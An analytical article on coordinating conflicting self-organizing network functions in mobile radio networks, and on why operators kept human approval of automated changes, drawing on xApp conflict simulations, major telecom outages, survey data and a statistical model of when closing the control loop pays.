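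- **Indirect:** One application changes an antenna's tilt while another changes a CIO. The settings differ, but both move the handover boundary, which may swing back and forth as each application responds to the other.
- **Implicit:** One application improves service for a group of users while another reduces the number of handovers. They interfere in a way that is hard to observe or trace to particular settings.

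The categories are less clear in practice. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) calls the Alliance's definitions incomplete and the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts hard to understand. Load balancing and robustness optimization can conflict either directly or indirectly. *QACM* (2024), a paper on resolving conflicts, classifies their conflict as direct when both change the CIO or the timer. The conflict is indirect if load balancing changes the CIO and robustness optimization changes only the hysteresis and the timer.

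The type of conflict determines when software can detect it. A controller can detect a direct conflict before it affects the network by comparing each new command with recent ones. It can do the same for an indirect conflict if someone has listed which settings affect the same thing. The controller in Adamczyk and Kliks's scheme detects an implicit conflict only after linking several drops in performance to recent commands, and by then some users have already had worse service.

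### Priority, locks and joint optimization

3GPP's *TS 28.627 V15.0.0* (2018) describes SON functions as in conflict when they try to change the same or associated settings and some may therefore miss their targets. Associated settings include the parameters of neighbouring cells. Operators can respond, for example, by ranking the functions, weighting their targets, blocking further changes to a setting for some time, or preferring certain ranges of values.

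The simplest way to coordinate conflicting functions is to rank them. If robustness optimization ranks first, the controller rejects any load-balancing command that conflicts with it. Adamczyk and Kliks tested this in a simulated network of 19 base stations and 380 users. Compared with no coordination, giving robustness optimization priority reduced handovers by more than 7%, but more calls were blocked because crowded cells could not move users to other cells. Giving load balancing priority reduced blocked calls by more than 7% but increased lost connections. A fixed ranking can't adapt if the better choice differs between a stadium and a motorway, or between morning and evening.

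After one function changes a setting, a lock prevents others from changing it for a period. This gives the first change time to show its effect, and it would stop the rapid swings in the load-balancing example if it lasted longer than the delay in the measurements. But a lock on the CIO doesn't prevent a change to the antenna's tilt unless the operator has linked the two. A lock also favours whichever function acts first, and it may hold a bad value in place while traffic changes.

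Joint optimization avoids these problems in principle by choosing all related settings together. *Joint Optimization of Coverage, Capacity and Load Balancing in Self-Organizing Networks* (2016) notes that most research had instead treated each function alone and ignored the conflicts. The paper calls choosing cells, antenna tilts and transmission powers together inherently challenging. One reason is the number of settings; Chaoub and colleagues cite an estimate of 2,000 configuration parameters for a typical 5G node.

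Joint optimization also requires a program that can predict the effect of every setting, but vendors keep many of their algorithms private. Applications can learn to cooperate, but Adamczyk and Kliks point out that developers have to design them to do so. In 2017, Moysen and Giupponi still listed coordination among the unsolved problems of commercial SON products.

Human approval is also a form of coordination. An engineer who reviews both functions' proposals may notice that they conflict, and the review slows the loop enough for new measurements to arrive. But each proposal can look sensible by itself, so one engineer could approve 5 dB for A on Monday and a colleague could approve 0 dB for B on Tuesday if neither checked the sum. Engineers also cannot review changes fast enough to handle conflicts that arise several times a second.

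### How much harm have researchers measured?

*Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) gives figures from a second simulation, in which load balancing and robustness optimization ran together. The simulation covered 200 seconds in an urban area with one large base station and seven small ones.

| Result | No coordination | Load balancing first | Robustness first |
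|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-pong handovers | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |
| All handovers | 5,630 | 5,701 | 5,415 |
| Lost connections | 204 | 217 | 204 |
| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |

The differences are small. Ping-pongs fell by 3% when robustness optimization had priority, and they made up about 60% of handovers in all three cases. Either the conflict was not their main cause, or priority does little to resolve it. A run with only one of the applications switched on would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Adamczyk and Kliks did not report one. The abstract describes lost connections as significantly reduced, although the table lists 204 both with and without coordination. The difference between 204 and 217 could easily be due to chance.

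*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) found larger effects for a different pair of functions in a simulation of 13 base stations and 117 users. One application raised a cell's transmission power to improve coverage, and another lowered it to save energy. The researchers compared applying every command, always favouring coverage, and a method they call triage.

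Triage predicts the weakest phone's signal after both commands, with a 3.36 dB margin of error based on earlier predictions. If the signal would stay above −95 dBm even in the pessimistic case, both commands go through. If it would fall below that level even in the optimistic case, the controller blocks or reduces the power cut. Otherwise, the controller delays the cut for up to two half-second cycles to see whether the situation becomes clearer. The reasoning is that some conflicts resolve themselves while others repeatedly cause damage, a distinction also made in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026).

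| Method | Throughput (Mbit/s) | Energy used (J) | Decisions with signal below −95 dBm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply every command | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Always favour coverage | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

These are averages over 20 runs with different random conditions, and the differences are far larger than the statistical uncertainty. Without coordination, the network was slower, used more energy and had weaker coverage, so neither application benefited from the conflict. The high percentages in the last column do not describe ordinary coverage, because the coverage application requests more power only when a signal is already weak.

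Surprisingly, triage also had better coverage than the method that always favoured coverage. The researchers credit its more selective interventions but do not show how these strengthened the signal. Their figure of 30% fewer interventions than with fixed priority comes from one selected run, in which triage overrode 280 of 400 conflicts, delayed a command in another 101 and let only 19 pass unchanged.

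An obvious fix for a conflict can be worse than leaving the conflict alone. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024) describes simulations in which robustness optimization and energy saving both changed the transmission power. Resetting the power to its default after a conflict led to more lost connections than applying the latest request.

Sinha and colleagues built conflicts between two applications into a test on real equipment. One application divided a cell's capacity among three groups of users, and no group's share could rise above 39%. The other guaranteed one phone in each group 40% of the whole cell, so each guarantee exceeded its group's share and the three together added up to 120% of the cell's capacity. In 17 minutes, the detector logged 147 cases of the first conflict and 49 of the second.

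The detector also logged 11 episodes in which a group's share changed repeatedly. Sinha and colleagues do not attribute them to the conflict, because variable traffic could have caused the same pattern. They did not measure whether the phones' service suffered in any of these cases. In the same test, the base station rejected 11 of the 207 commands addressed to individual phones because the application was using identifiers that had changed when the phones reconnected.

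The testbed shows that contradictory commands can reach a real base station. The evidence of harm to users in these studies, including lost connections, blocked calls, lower speeds and weaker coverage, comes only from simulations. Sinha and colleagues list two earlier hardware experiments on such conflicts, one with a single phone and the other with three. Neither the testbed nor those experiments involved a commercial network, where thousands of cells affect each other and outages have had several other causes.

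## Did outages justify the caution?

No inquiry or company seems to have publicly traced a major outage to a SON function. A case may exist in a regulator's or operator's files, and smaller failures could easily have gone unpublished.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets a high threshold for reporting outages. According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), a mobile operator must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user minutes (users multiplied by minutes). A cell with 500 users would have to be out of service for 30 hours to reach that number. A few other conditions trigger a report, such as a possible effect on an emergency call centre. The FCC also presumes the reports are confidential.

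A badly chosen cell individual offset (CIO) would rarely come close to that threshold. It might triple the dropped calls between two cells for a week, until an engineer noticed and corrected it. The operator would record this in its own statistics but have no duty to publish it. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that SON was safe, and operators' staff may have seen failures that outsiders never heard about.

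Five large outages in systems other than SON are better documented. In each, automatic behaviour or a missing automatic safeguard helped turn a small problem into a large one.

### Recovery software that spread a failure

On 15 January 1990, a routine self-test showed that a telephone switch in New York was close to its load limit. Switches are the computers that route calls, and AT&T's long-distance network had 114 of them. According to *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper that draws on press reports and books, the switch stopped accepting calls, reset itself in four seconds and then sent out the messages that had accumulated in the meantime.

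Another switch received two of these messages less than ten milliseconds apart, while it was still recording that New York was back in service. Because of a software error, it wrote the second message over other data instead of storing it for later. The switch detected the damage, activated its backup and reset itself, but another pair of closely timed messages shut down the backup too. When this switch recovered, it sent out its own backlog, which caused the same failure elsewhere.

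All 114 switches had the same error, a single misplaced command in their recovery software. AT&T had introduced it in an update about six weeks earlier. The error had gone unnoticed in testing and through the busy Christmas season, presumably because it took effect only when two messages arrived almost together at a switch that was already busy.

The network took nine hours to recover, and more than 50 million calls failed, almost half of those attempted. The engineers' standard procedures did not work at first, and the network became stable only at 11:30 p.m., when traffic was lighter. AT&T's chairman, Robert Allen, admitted that operators had made matters worse by refusing to give customers the numbers for reaching competitors' networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990). Burke gives no figure for emergency calls. Most emergency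 calls are local, so they probably did not depend on the long-distance network.

Resetting a damaged switch is a sensible precaution if the other switches keep working. The precaution failed here because each reset produced the conditions for the next. Similarly, control loops that are stable alone can become unstable together.

### Maintenance software that acted too widely

Google's outage of 2 June 2019 affected a cloud computing network, and the company's account does not mention emergency calls. Google Cloud (2019) describes software that manages maintenance in its data centres. When a site needs work on its power supply, for example, the software moves the programs running there or pauses them until the work is done.

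That Sunday at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, the software began a maintenance event at one site. Two incorrect settings allowed it to stop the programs that control Google's network, and a bug allowed it to stop them at several other sites as well. Google had designed the network to run for a while without these programs, and it did so for several minutes. Then connections between some of the sites failed. The affected regions lost the use of more than half their network capacity, according to another Google Cloud statement, and the remaining capacity could not carry the traffic.

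Engineers received an alert within two minutes. But their diagnostic tools relied on the same congested network, so the engineers did not find the cause and halt the maintenance software until 1:01 p.m. They also had to rebuild configuration data that the control programs had lost. Full service returned at 4:10 p.m., almost four and a half hours after the outage began.

The command would have been routine if it had stopped programs only at the site under maintenance. It caused damage because it reached many places at once, a risk operators can reduce by making changes in stages.

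### Two floods of routing information

Routers, the devices that forward internet traffic, exchange lists of the destinations they can reach. Each router can process only a limited number of entries. Sudden floods of this routing information shut down the networks of two national operators, Rogers in Canada in 2022 and Optus in Australia in 2023.

The most detailed account of the Canadian outage is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024), an independent report for the country's telecoms regulator. At 4:43 a.m. that day, Rogers staff deleted a filter while cleaning up the configuration of some routers. The filter had kept a huge number of internet routes out of the core network, the central part that carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. The core routers had no limit on how much routing information they accepted,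 so they ran out of memory and processing capacity and began to fail within two minutes.

More than 12 million customers lost service. Rogers restored it gradually, and the outage lasted until 7 a.m. the next day, about 26 hours after it began. Engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. The management network they used for repairs depended on the core network that had failed, and many engineers had only Rogers phones. They had also made several other changes that night and at first suspected the wrong one. Once they knew the cause, they let phones back onto the network slowly so that millions of simultaneous attempts to register would not overload it again.

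Many customers could not reach 9-1-1. The base stations kept transmitting while the core network was down, so most phones stayed connected to Rogers and did not try a competitor's network. Rogers notified the companies that run the 9-1-1 network almost four hours after the filter was deleted.

In Australia, a surge of routing information entered the Optus network from outside at 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, when traffic shifted to a different link during a software upgrade at an internet exchange run by Optus's parent company, Singtel. About 90 routers exceeded a preset safety limit and disconnected themselves, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. Optus told the Senate that these limits were default settings, according to iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. Its chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, testified that her team had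 not known about the failsafe. Cisco, which made the routers, said that they had "performed as configured".

The Optus outage affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers. Staff had to restart around 100 devices at 14 locations, and Optus declared the outage over at 4 p.m., 12 hours after it began. The company first told the Senate that 229 emergency calls had failed, but two months later it raised the figure to at least 2,697. The calls probably failed for a reason similar to the one in Canada. Optus's 4G and 5G base stations stopped transmitting when the core network failed, but some 3G stations kept transmitting, and phones near them may not have looked for another network.

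Rogers' routers crashed because they had no limit on the routing information they accepted. Optus's routers had a limit and disconnected when they reached it, but customers still lost service. Xona Partners recommends overload protection for all operators. The Optus outage is consistent with that advice, but it shows that operators also need to plan for what happens when routers reach the limit. If 90 routers have the same limit and receive the same information, they are likely to disconnect together, along with the spare routers that should take over.

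### How five successes lowered Rogers' guard

Rogers had a human approval process for network changes. It deleted the filter in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that it had originally rated as high risk. But an algorithm calculated the rating for each phase and lowered it after earlier successes. The rating fell to medium after the first phase and was low for the sixth, so staff did not have to examine the change more closely, seek approval from senior colleagues or test it in a laboratory. Xona Partners found that the low rating went against industry norms, which require close scrutiny and a laboratory test for such a change.

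The algorithm treated the phases as repeated trials of the same change. But the earlier phases had involved different changes, so their success revealed little about what would happen without the filter. Even if the phases had all been alike, five successes would have been weak evidence, because a change that fails 20% of the time still succeeds five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Earlier successes also don't show how much damage a failure would do, and this change could affect the entire core network.

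The same problem applies to moving from open to closed loop, because 3GPP left each operator to decide when it had enough evidence. A function that has changed thousands of cell individual offsets (CIOs) without trouble has a far longer record than Rogers had after five phases. That record is a good reason to let it change more CIOs under similar conditions, but weak evidence that it can safely start changing antenna tilts or cope with its first stadium crowd.

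Rogers has since replaced the algorithm with one that would have rated the deletion as high risk. But Xona Partners notes that the new algorithm is complex and that only use will show how well it works.

### A shutdown meant as protection

AT&T's mobile network failed at 2:45 a.m. on 22 February 2024, three minutes after an employee had added equipment to increase capacity. The FCC found that the equipment was misconfigured and that nobody had carried out the peer review AT&T's own procedures required. Other equipment passed the resulting errors further into the network. To keep the errors from spreading, the network then automatically entered "protect mode", which cut the base stations off from the systems that process voice calls and 5G data.

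The outage disconnected every AT&T mobile customer in the country. It affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million voice calls, including more than 25,000 calls to 911. Some phones could still reach 911 through another operator's network, but those that connected to an AT&T base station could not.

AT&T reversed the change in just under two hours, but the network took more than ten hours longer to recover fully because all the phones tried to register again at once and overwhelmed the registration systems. AT&T prioritized FirstNet, its service for police, firefighters and other emergency workers, and restored FirstNet's infrastructure by 5 a.m. Some 911 calls from other customers continued to fail into the afternoon.

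Protect mode may have prevented worse damage, but the FCC did not estimate what would have happened without it. In its report, the FCC criticized AT&T for not preparing for the rush of registrations that was bound to follow. It also concluded that suitable controls in the neighbouring equipment would have contained the error, so the network would not have needed to enter protect mode.

### Which part failed?

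People made mistakes before each of these outages. A programmer misplaced a command in AT&T's 1989 software update, Rogers staff deleted a filter in 2022, and an AT&T employee misconfigured new equipment in 2024. At Google and Optus, the mistakes were unsuitable settings that had caused no harm before the outages.

In the two AT&T outages and the Optus outage, automatic protection or recovery then caused most of the damage. At Rogers, the problem was a missing automatic limit. Google's maintenance software stopped the wrong programs, but it was not protecting or repairing anything at the time.

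None of the five outages involved faulty optimization, in which software tries to improve a network but chooses a worse setting. Operators were most reluctant to automate optimization, but the outages provide little evidence about whether load balancing or handover tuning is safe without approval. They are more relevant to self-healing, which also responds to faults automatically, and to centralized SON (C-SON), which can send commands to many cells at once. Even these comparisons are limited, because a wrong setting in the radio access network (RAN) usually affects only some cells, whereas the failures at Rogers, Optus and AT&T all involved a core network on which every customer depended.

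### Do people cause more outages than software?

The obvious objection to requiring human approval is that people cause outages too, perhaps more often than automation does. According to an FCC notice issued after the AT&T report (FCC, 2024), recent outage data show how much preparation any change to a working network requires.

In another outage, in September 2025, an Optus firewall upgrade prevented about 600 calls from reaching Australia's emergency number over almost 14 hours. An independent review found at least 10 mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia, according to Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025). The review linked two deaths to the failed calls. Chisholm, a government official, had earlier put the number at three in his *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*.

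Systematic comparisons are rare, and one of the few is old. Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classified the outages that American telephone companies reported to the FCC between April 1992 and March 1994. Companies had to report any outage that affected more than 30,000 customers. These are his figures for the causes that the companies could control:

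| Cause | Outages | Average duration (minutes) | Customer minutes lost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by company staff | 77 | 149 | 2,349 |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 160 | 1,211 |
| Software failures | 44 | 119 | 356 |

Staff errors caused almost twice as many outages as software did and more than six times as much lost service. Kuhn gave two likely reasons why the software outages were short. About half of the code in a telephone switch served to detect and correct errors. Staff also monitored the switches around the clock and could step in when the software failed to recover, often only having to restart a switch.

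These figures support the objection, but less strongly than they seem to. Kuhn did not report how many changes people and software each made, so we can't calculate an error rate for either. Most of his software failures were errors in the programs that ran the switches, which are different from SON. Of the 44 software failures, 31 occurred while the software was in recovery mode, as AT&T's switches had been when they failed in 1990.

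Kuhn's totals also depend on the years he studied, and his data begin after the 1990 collapse. A nine-hour outage affecting about 660,000 customers would equal all the service lost to software failures in his two years. The 1990 collapse blocked more than 50 million calls, so it must have affected many more people than that. A two-year sample can easily miss the worst software failures if they are rare but very large.

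The details of the recent outages are a better argument for automation. Human review was supposed to prevent the errors at both Rogers and AT&T, but the Rogers audit did not flag the deletion and the AT&T review never took place. A program that compared the new configuration with a list of forbidden changes would have run the check even for routine work. AT&T's procedures now prevent maintenance from starting until someone confirms that the required reviews are complete.

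Xona Partners also lists automated audits and automatic rollback to an earlier configuration among the industry's established safeguards. Rogers had not set up automatic rollback on the routers involved, but Xona Partners was unsure whether it would have helped the routers that had lost their filter. Rogers has since automated parts of its process for making changes. Xona Partners approved, but advised Rogers to keep auditing the new tools in case they cause an outage.

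In these examples, software checks changes that people propose, whereas in open-loop SON a person checks changes that software proposes. An operator can consistently want both. The record gives good reason to have a second check of some kind on any change that could affect a whole network, but much weaker reason to require that a person do the checking, especially for a change that affects two cells and is easy to reverse.

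### The outages and the 2008 standards

The NGMN Alliance and 3GPP both wrote an approval step into their requirements in December 2008. Google's outage came more than ten years later, and those at Rogers, Optus and AT&T Mobility came later still, so they cannot have caused the caution in those documents, though they seem to illustrate it well.

The 1990 collapse and a series of similar failures soon afterwards could have contributed to the caution. In the later failures, customers in California, Pennsylvania and elsewhere lost service, and Time magazine reported that the manufacturer, DSC Communications, blamed flaws in its own signalling software. Many of the people who drafted the 2008 requirements had probably heard of these failures, since they worked for telephone companies or their suppliers, but whether the failures influenced them is a guess. 3GPP's own explanation was that operators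 would need time to trust SON's reliability. SON was a new kind of software with no record in live networks, which would have been reason enough for caution.

The later outages might still have led operators to keep an approval step they would otherwise have dropped, but the companies' responses do not clearly show this. Google switched off its maintenance software until it had better safeguards, AT&T enforced human review more strictly, and Rogers introduced more automation. None of these measures concerned SON, so only testimony from the engineers and managers who ran it could show whether the outages changed their minds.

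## Why did engineers and managers keep the approval step?

Few engineers have publicly explained why they wanted to approve changes themselves. Most accounts of their reluctance come from companies that sold automation. These companies had dealt with many operators and probably knew the objections well, but they had a commercial interest in presenting the objections as something a good product would overcome.

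### What an engineer stood to lose

Operators typically judge their radio teams by whether key performance indicators (KPIs) meet certain thresholds, according to Cisco, which was selling SON software at the time.

Fixed performance targets give engineers a reason to be cautious. Suppose a region has to keep its dropped-call rate below 1%, and the rate is now 0.8%. If the software lowers it to 0.7%, the engineer in charge still meets the target. If the software raises it to 1.1%, the engineer misses the target and has to explain why. The company might gain on average from switching on the software, but the engineer who does so carries much of the risk. Engineers also had a safer way to protect their KPIs. Cisco observed that they often added sites or radio channels earlier than necessary because careful tuning took too long.

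Managers also worried about responsibility for failures. *End-to-end network automation* (Gilbert, 2020), a briefing by the consultancy STL Partners, reports that operators feared automatic execution would leave no clear chain of command. One Western European operator had software that detected floods of hostile traffic and recommended countermeasures. The software could also carry them out, but the operator left that feature off for some time, until it had enough confidence in the recommendations.

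The question of responsibility is still open. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) lists accountability among the things operators could compromise by moving too much authority into the control loop.

### Why engineers doubted the software

In RCR Wireless' *Self optimizing networks* (2011), a former radio engineer recalled discussions of self-optimizing networks some 15 years earlier. Engineers were sceptical, and operators even more so, because they "did not believe equipment vendors knew enough about operating networks". The columnist thought this objection had weakened by 2011 because vendors now ran many networks under contract.

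Other engineers had tried the tools and been disappointed. Cisco had seen several cases of engineers switching off distributed SON (D-SON) functions for neighbour lists after the functions added distant cells as neighbours or made neighbour relations flip back and forth. Many engineers maintained their own lists instead, which took more than 30 minutes a day. Cisco sold a centralized alternative, so it had a motive to criticize D-SON. But the example is notable because operators had accepted automatic neighbour relations (ANR) more readily than any other function.

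Engineers also couldn't inspect how the software reached its decisions. Frenzel (2016) explains in *Objective-Driven Operations of Self-Organizing Networks*, a doctoral thesis written at Nokia, that vendors kept their algorithms secret to protect their research investment. Typically the vendor configured the functions at installation, and the operator seldom changed the settings later because doing so might cause harm. Distrust could reduce supervision as well as increase it, because an operator afraid to touch a running function would leave it on old settings.

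SON suppliers acknowledged that operators feared outages. In *Preventing Conflict in Self-Optimizing Networks*, Larmour (2013), head of marketing at Celcite, which sold centralized SON (C-SON), wrote that operators were sometimes wary because an autonomous system could cause an outage without human involvement. He described a scenario he called theoretical, "Runaway SON", in which the software corrects a fault in one cell, treats the effects on other cells as new faults and keeps spreading the error. He also reported that some operators had moved from open to closed loop in as little as four weeks, which presumably describes the fastest customers. In Pipeline's *SON*, a trade article from about 2013, a representative of another supplier said that open loop helped reduce the anxiety many had felt when SON was first introduced.

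Some managers were enthusiastic. Cayetano Carbajo, chief technology officer of Telefónica's German business, told Business Chief Europe (2016) that his company was among the most successful users of SON tools. He did not say how many of the tools' changes his engineers approved.

### Barriers that operators named in surveys

Four surveys from the start of the pandemic or earlier give a broader view, though none isolates the approval step. IEEE ComSoc's *Infonetics* (2013) summarizes the survey in which 87% of operators had deployed SON. VanillaPlus' *AI, SON and the self-driving cellular network* covers a survey by the analyst firm Rethink Technology Research, and Wireless One reprints the results of a later one. STL Partners' briefing draws on interviews with ten operators.

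| Survey | Who answered | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Infonetics, 2013 | Operators with a quarter of the world's mobile subscribers; number not given | "Overall implementation" was the top technical challenge for a large majority |
| Rethink, about 2018 | Operators' strategy departments; number not given | 51% put finding skilled people among the top two barriers to adding AI to SON, followed by cost and uncertain returns |
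| Rethink, 2019 | Operators, compared with their answers a year earlier; number not given | Fear of organizational upheaval, immature technology and lack of urgency |
| Gilbert, January–March 2020 | Ten operators: five based in Europe, three in Asia-Pacific, two in North America | Organizational and cultural problems more than technical ones |

Infonetics and Rethink sold their full reports to the industry. STL Partners had a sponsor, and Juniper Networks, which markets "self-driving" networks, hosts a copy of the briefing.

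Rethink's 2019 survey is the clearest sign that operators had postponed their plans. A year earlier, 21% of operators had expected to automate more than 60% of their processes for planning, deploying, managing and optimizing the radio access network (RAN) by the end of 2020. By 2019, only 14% did. (Mobile Europe's *Operators’ plans for 5G network automation are ‘grinding to a halt’* gives the earlier figure as 20%.) If 50 operators took part, three or four changing their minds would account for the drop.

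Even the lower expectations may have been optimistic. Caroline Gabriel, who ran the 2019 survey, later worked on a survey of 36 large operators. In 2023, about two-thirds of them had automated fewer than 20% of RAN tasks (Gabriel and Okeleke, 2024, *AI could transform RAN automation strategies, but this will require ecosystem collaboration*).

### Which barriers explain the approval step?

Many of these barriers explain why an operator would put off buying SON, but not why it would buy SON and then leave it in open loop. Hiring specialists and integrating SON with old systems each cost roughly the same in open or closed loop. Weak savings also mostly delay the purchase. Gilbert found that operators could often justify a single automation project but struggled to link larger programmes to specific savings. Once the software is running, uncertain savings are if anything a reason to close the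 loop, because approval uses staff time.

Poor data is a better explanation. Operators told Gilbert that data from older systems often arrived late or in inconsistent formats, and that staff sometimes had to clean it by hand. An engineer might notice that a proposed change is based on a faulty counter, whereas a closed loop would make the change. Immature technology is also a reason to require approval, if "immature" means that the software still makes mistakes. It is unclear from Rethink's published findings whether operators meant this or only that products lacked features.

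An operator can trust the software and still dread the reorganization that comes with it. Ericsson, a vendor, wrote in 2019 that retraining staff and introducing new working methods were by far the toughest challenges, according to *From 5G network automation to building a 'self-operating network'* (Kinney, 2019). An approval step lets existing teams keep their roles, at least for a while.

Fear of job loss is a plausible reason for keeping the approval step, but it is hard to document. In RCR Wireless' *LTE self-organizing networks and the RF optimization engineer* (2012), Maria Luiza Kunert, an adviser at Brazil's telecoms regulator, estimated that standardized SON features covered about 70% of a radio optimization engineer's duties. She told engineers not to worry, because complicated networks would still give them plenty of work. Figures cited by Frenzel show that employment in German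 telecommunications fell by a quarter between 2004 and 2014, from 225,300 to 168,900. SON can't have caused much of that decline, because it only began to spread towards the end of the period, but the workforce was already shrinking when it arrived.

Gilbert found that employees often still suspected automation was meant to cut jobs. Some operators avoided the conflict by automating work only as people retired. More recently, though, an executive at the test-equipment company Viavi said in Fierce Network's *Autonomous networking has a people problem* that operators can hardly find anyone willing to do manual operations work.

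Even so, the approval step is a weak way to protect jobs. In open-loop mode, the software already does the measuring and calculating that used to fill an engineer's day. Engineers who mainly feared for their jobs had more reason to oppose the software altogether than to defend the approval step.

### When does closing the loop pay?

A simple model shows how much evidence a careful operator would need. Let g be the average gain from making a change without approval, including the engineer's time and the benefit of acting sooner. Let p be the probability that the change causes a serious failure which an engineer would have prevented, and let L be the loss from that failure. Closing the loop pays if

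**g > p × L**

If one failure costs 100,000 times the gain from one change, p must be below 1 in 100,000.

The operator doesn't know p, the probability that a change causes a failure, but it can estimate an upper bound by counting changes. If n independent changes have all gone well, the probability of that record was (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reading about operations with no recorded complications. The operator needs about 300,000 clean changes to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, or about 474,000 changes if one of them causes a failure.

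An operator could reasonably accept fewer clean changes, because the upper bound is a pessimistic estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, examines how prior knowledge can be used when no failures have occurred. If the operator initially considered every value of the failure probability p equally likely, its average estimate of p after n clean changes would be about 1/n, and 100,000 changes would be enough. Good results from another operator's network could further reduce the number of changes needed.

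The size of the loss matters just as much. If the loss from a failure is only 1,000 times the gain from a clean change, 3,000 clean changes are enough even by the stricter standard. An operator can therefore be right to let ANR run without approval while keeping an approval step for software that retunes a whole city, even if both have the same record.

Larmour's four weeks look short by this measure. To collect 300,000 changes in that time, engineers would have to approve one every eight seconds, day and night. The operators that switched so quickly must have expected smaller losses, approved changes in large batches or relied on something other than their own count.

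The record from open-loop operation is also biased. Engineers reject the proposals that look worst, so the changes that go ahead are safer than those the software would have made alone. The operator knows how many proposals were rejected, but not what effect they would have had.

### What approval costs

Cisco claimed that its software had performed 8 billion SON actions in 12 months in one national network. It gave the rate as 162 actions a second, but 8 billion a year is about 254 a second. Cisco's other figure, 8,000 actions per cell, is consistent with the 8 billion total if the network had a million cells.

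Nobody could approve these actions one by one. At ten seconds each, that would take 22 million hours, or a year's work for about 12,000 engineers. But Cisco did not define "action". The software may perform dozens of actions to shift traffic away from a crowded cell in small steps and later restore the original settings, and an engineer could approve them all as one plan.

The main drawback of requiring approval is probably that some changes never get made. Cisco estimated that an engineer needs more than two hours to rebalance one crowded cell by hand, so most such cells stay unbalanced. Approving a finished proposal is much faster, but a proposal to relieve congestion at a stadium is useless if the engineer opens it after the match.

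If 1 in 100,000 actions caused a serious failure, 8 billion actions a year would cause 80,000 serious failures, or more than 200 a day. No operator would tolerate that, so the typical action must have been much safer than in this example, or its failures much less serious.

### Why a clean record can mislead

At 254 actions a second, a network would reach 300,000 actions in about 20 minutes. Few engineers would accept 20 minutes without a failure as proof that the software is safe, and they would be right. The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out, and SON changes usually meet neither condition.

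Suppose the software retunes 1,000 cells every night with the same algorithm and data, so that the changes are either all good or all bad. After 300 clean nights, the operator has 300,000 clean changes but only 300 independent trials, so the upper bound on the probability of a bad night is 3/300, or 1%. If a night's gain and loss are both 1,000 times as large as for a single change, the probability of a bad night still has to be below 1 in 100,000. To show that, the operator would need 300,000 clean nights, which is more than 800 years.

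Real changes are partly correlated, so the right number lies between those for fully independent and perfectly correlated changes. But the most serious failures tend to be correlated. AT&T's 114 switches ran for weeks with the same error before it took effect in January 1990, and Rogers' algorithm lowered a risk rating after successes in changes that had tested something else.

The probability of failure also changes over time. A software update can introduce a new error, and a new type of phone can respond differently to old settings. After either change, the operator should, strictly speaking, gather at least some of its evidence again. An operator that waited for statistical proof might never remove the approval step, so it needs other grounds for trust or a way to limit the loss from a failure.

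### Was the caution irrational?

Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust is appropriate when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, where people rely on automation in situations it can't handle, and too little leads to disuse, where they reject automation that would have helped. People also need to trust each function according to its own abilities and adjust that trust when the situation changes.

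Lee and See describe three kinds of information that trust in automation can be based on: how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers intended it for. Operators had little of this information in 2008, because SON was new and vendors kept the algorithms secret. The designers' intentions were known in outline, but vendors also had commercial motives. As a product built up a record, operators came to base their trust mostly on its performance. Lee and See note that trust can be fragile when it has only one basis, which may be why 3GPP's procedure had operators go all the way back to manual operation after one unexpected result.

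Caution was therefore reasonable at the start, and it remained reasonable for functions that could affect many cells at once. Operators also partly followed Lee and See's advice to match trust to each function, since they accepted ANR years before wider optimization. Caution is harder to defend where an operator kept approving small, reversible changes after years of good results, because by then the drawbacks of the approval step probably outweighed its benefits. The engineers may still have acted rationally, given how their employers judged them.

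### Real control or routine?

The model assumes that an engineer would have prevented the failure. But if engineers approve every change, the approval step only adds delay and doesn't prevent any failures.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives several reasons to expect this. A company installs automation because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than people can, the checker can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. People who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

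The approval step also depends on the engineer's skill. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. An engineer who has tuned handovers for ten years is more likely than someone who has only ever approved proposals to sense that a cell individual offset (CIO) of 5 dB is wrong for a particular street. The approval step may therefore be most useful when the software is new and become less useful as experienced engineers retire.

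Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators may have to notice a rare fault and react within minutes. Approving a SON proposal is easier in some ways, because the software presents each decision and the engineer has time to consider it. But people can defer to a computer even when they have evidence against it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* calls this tendency automation bias.

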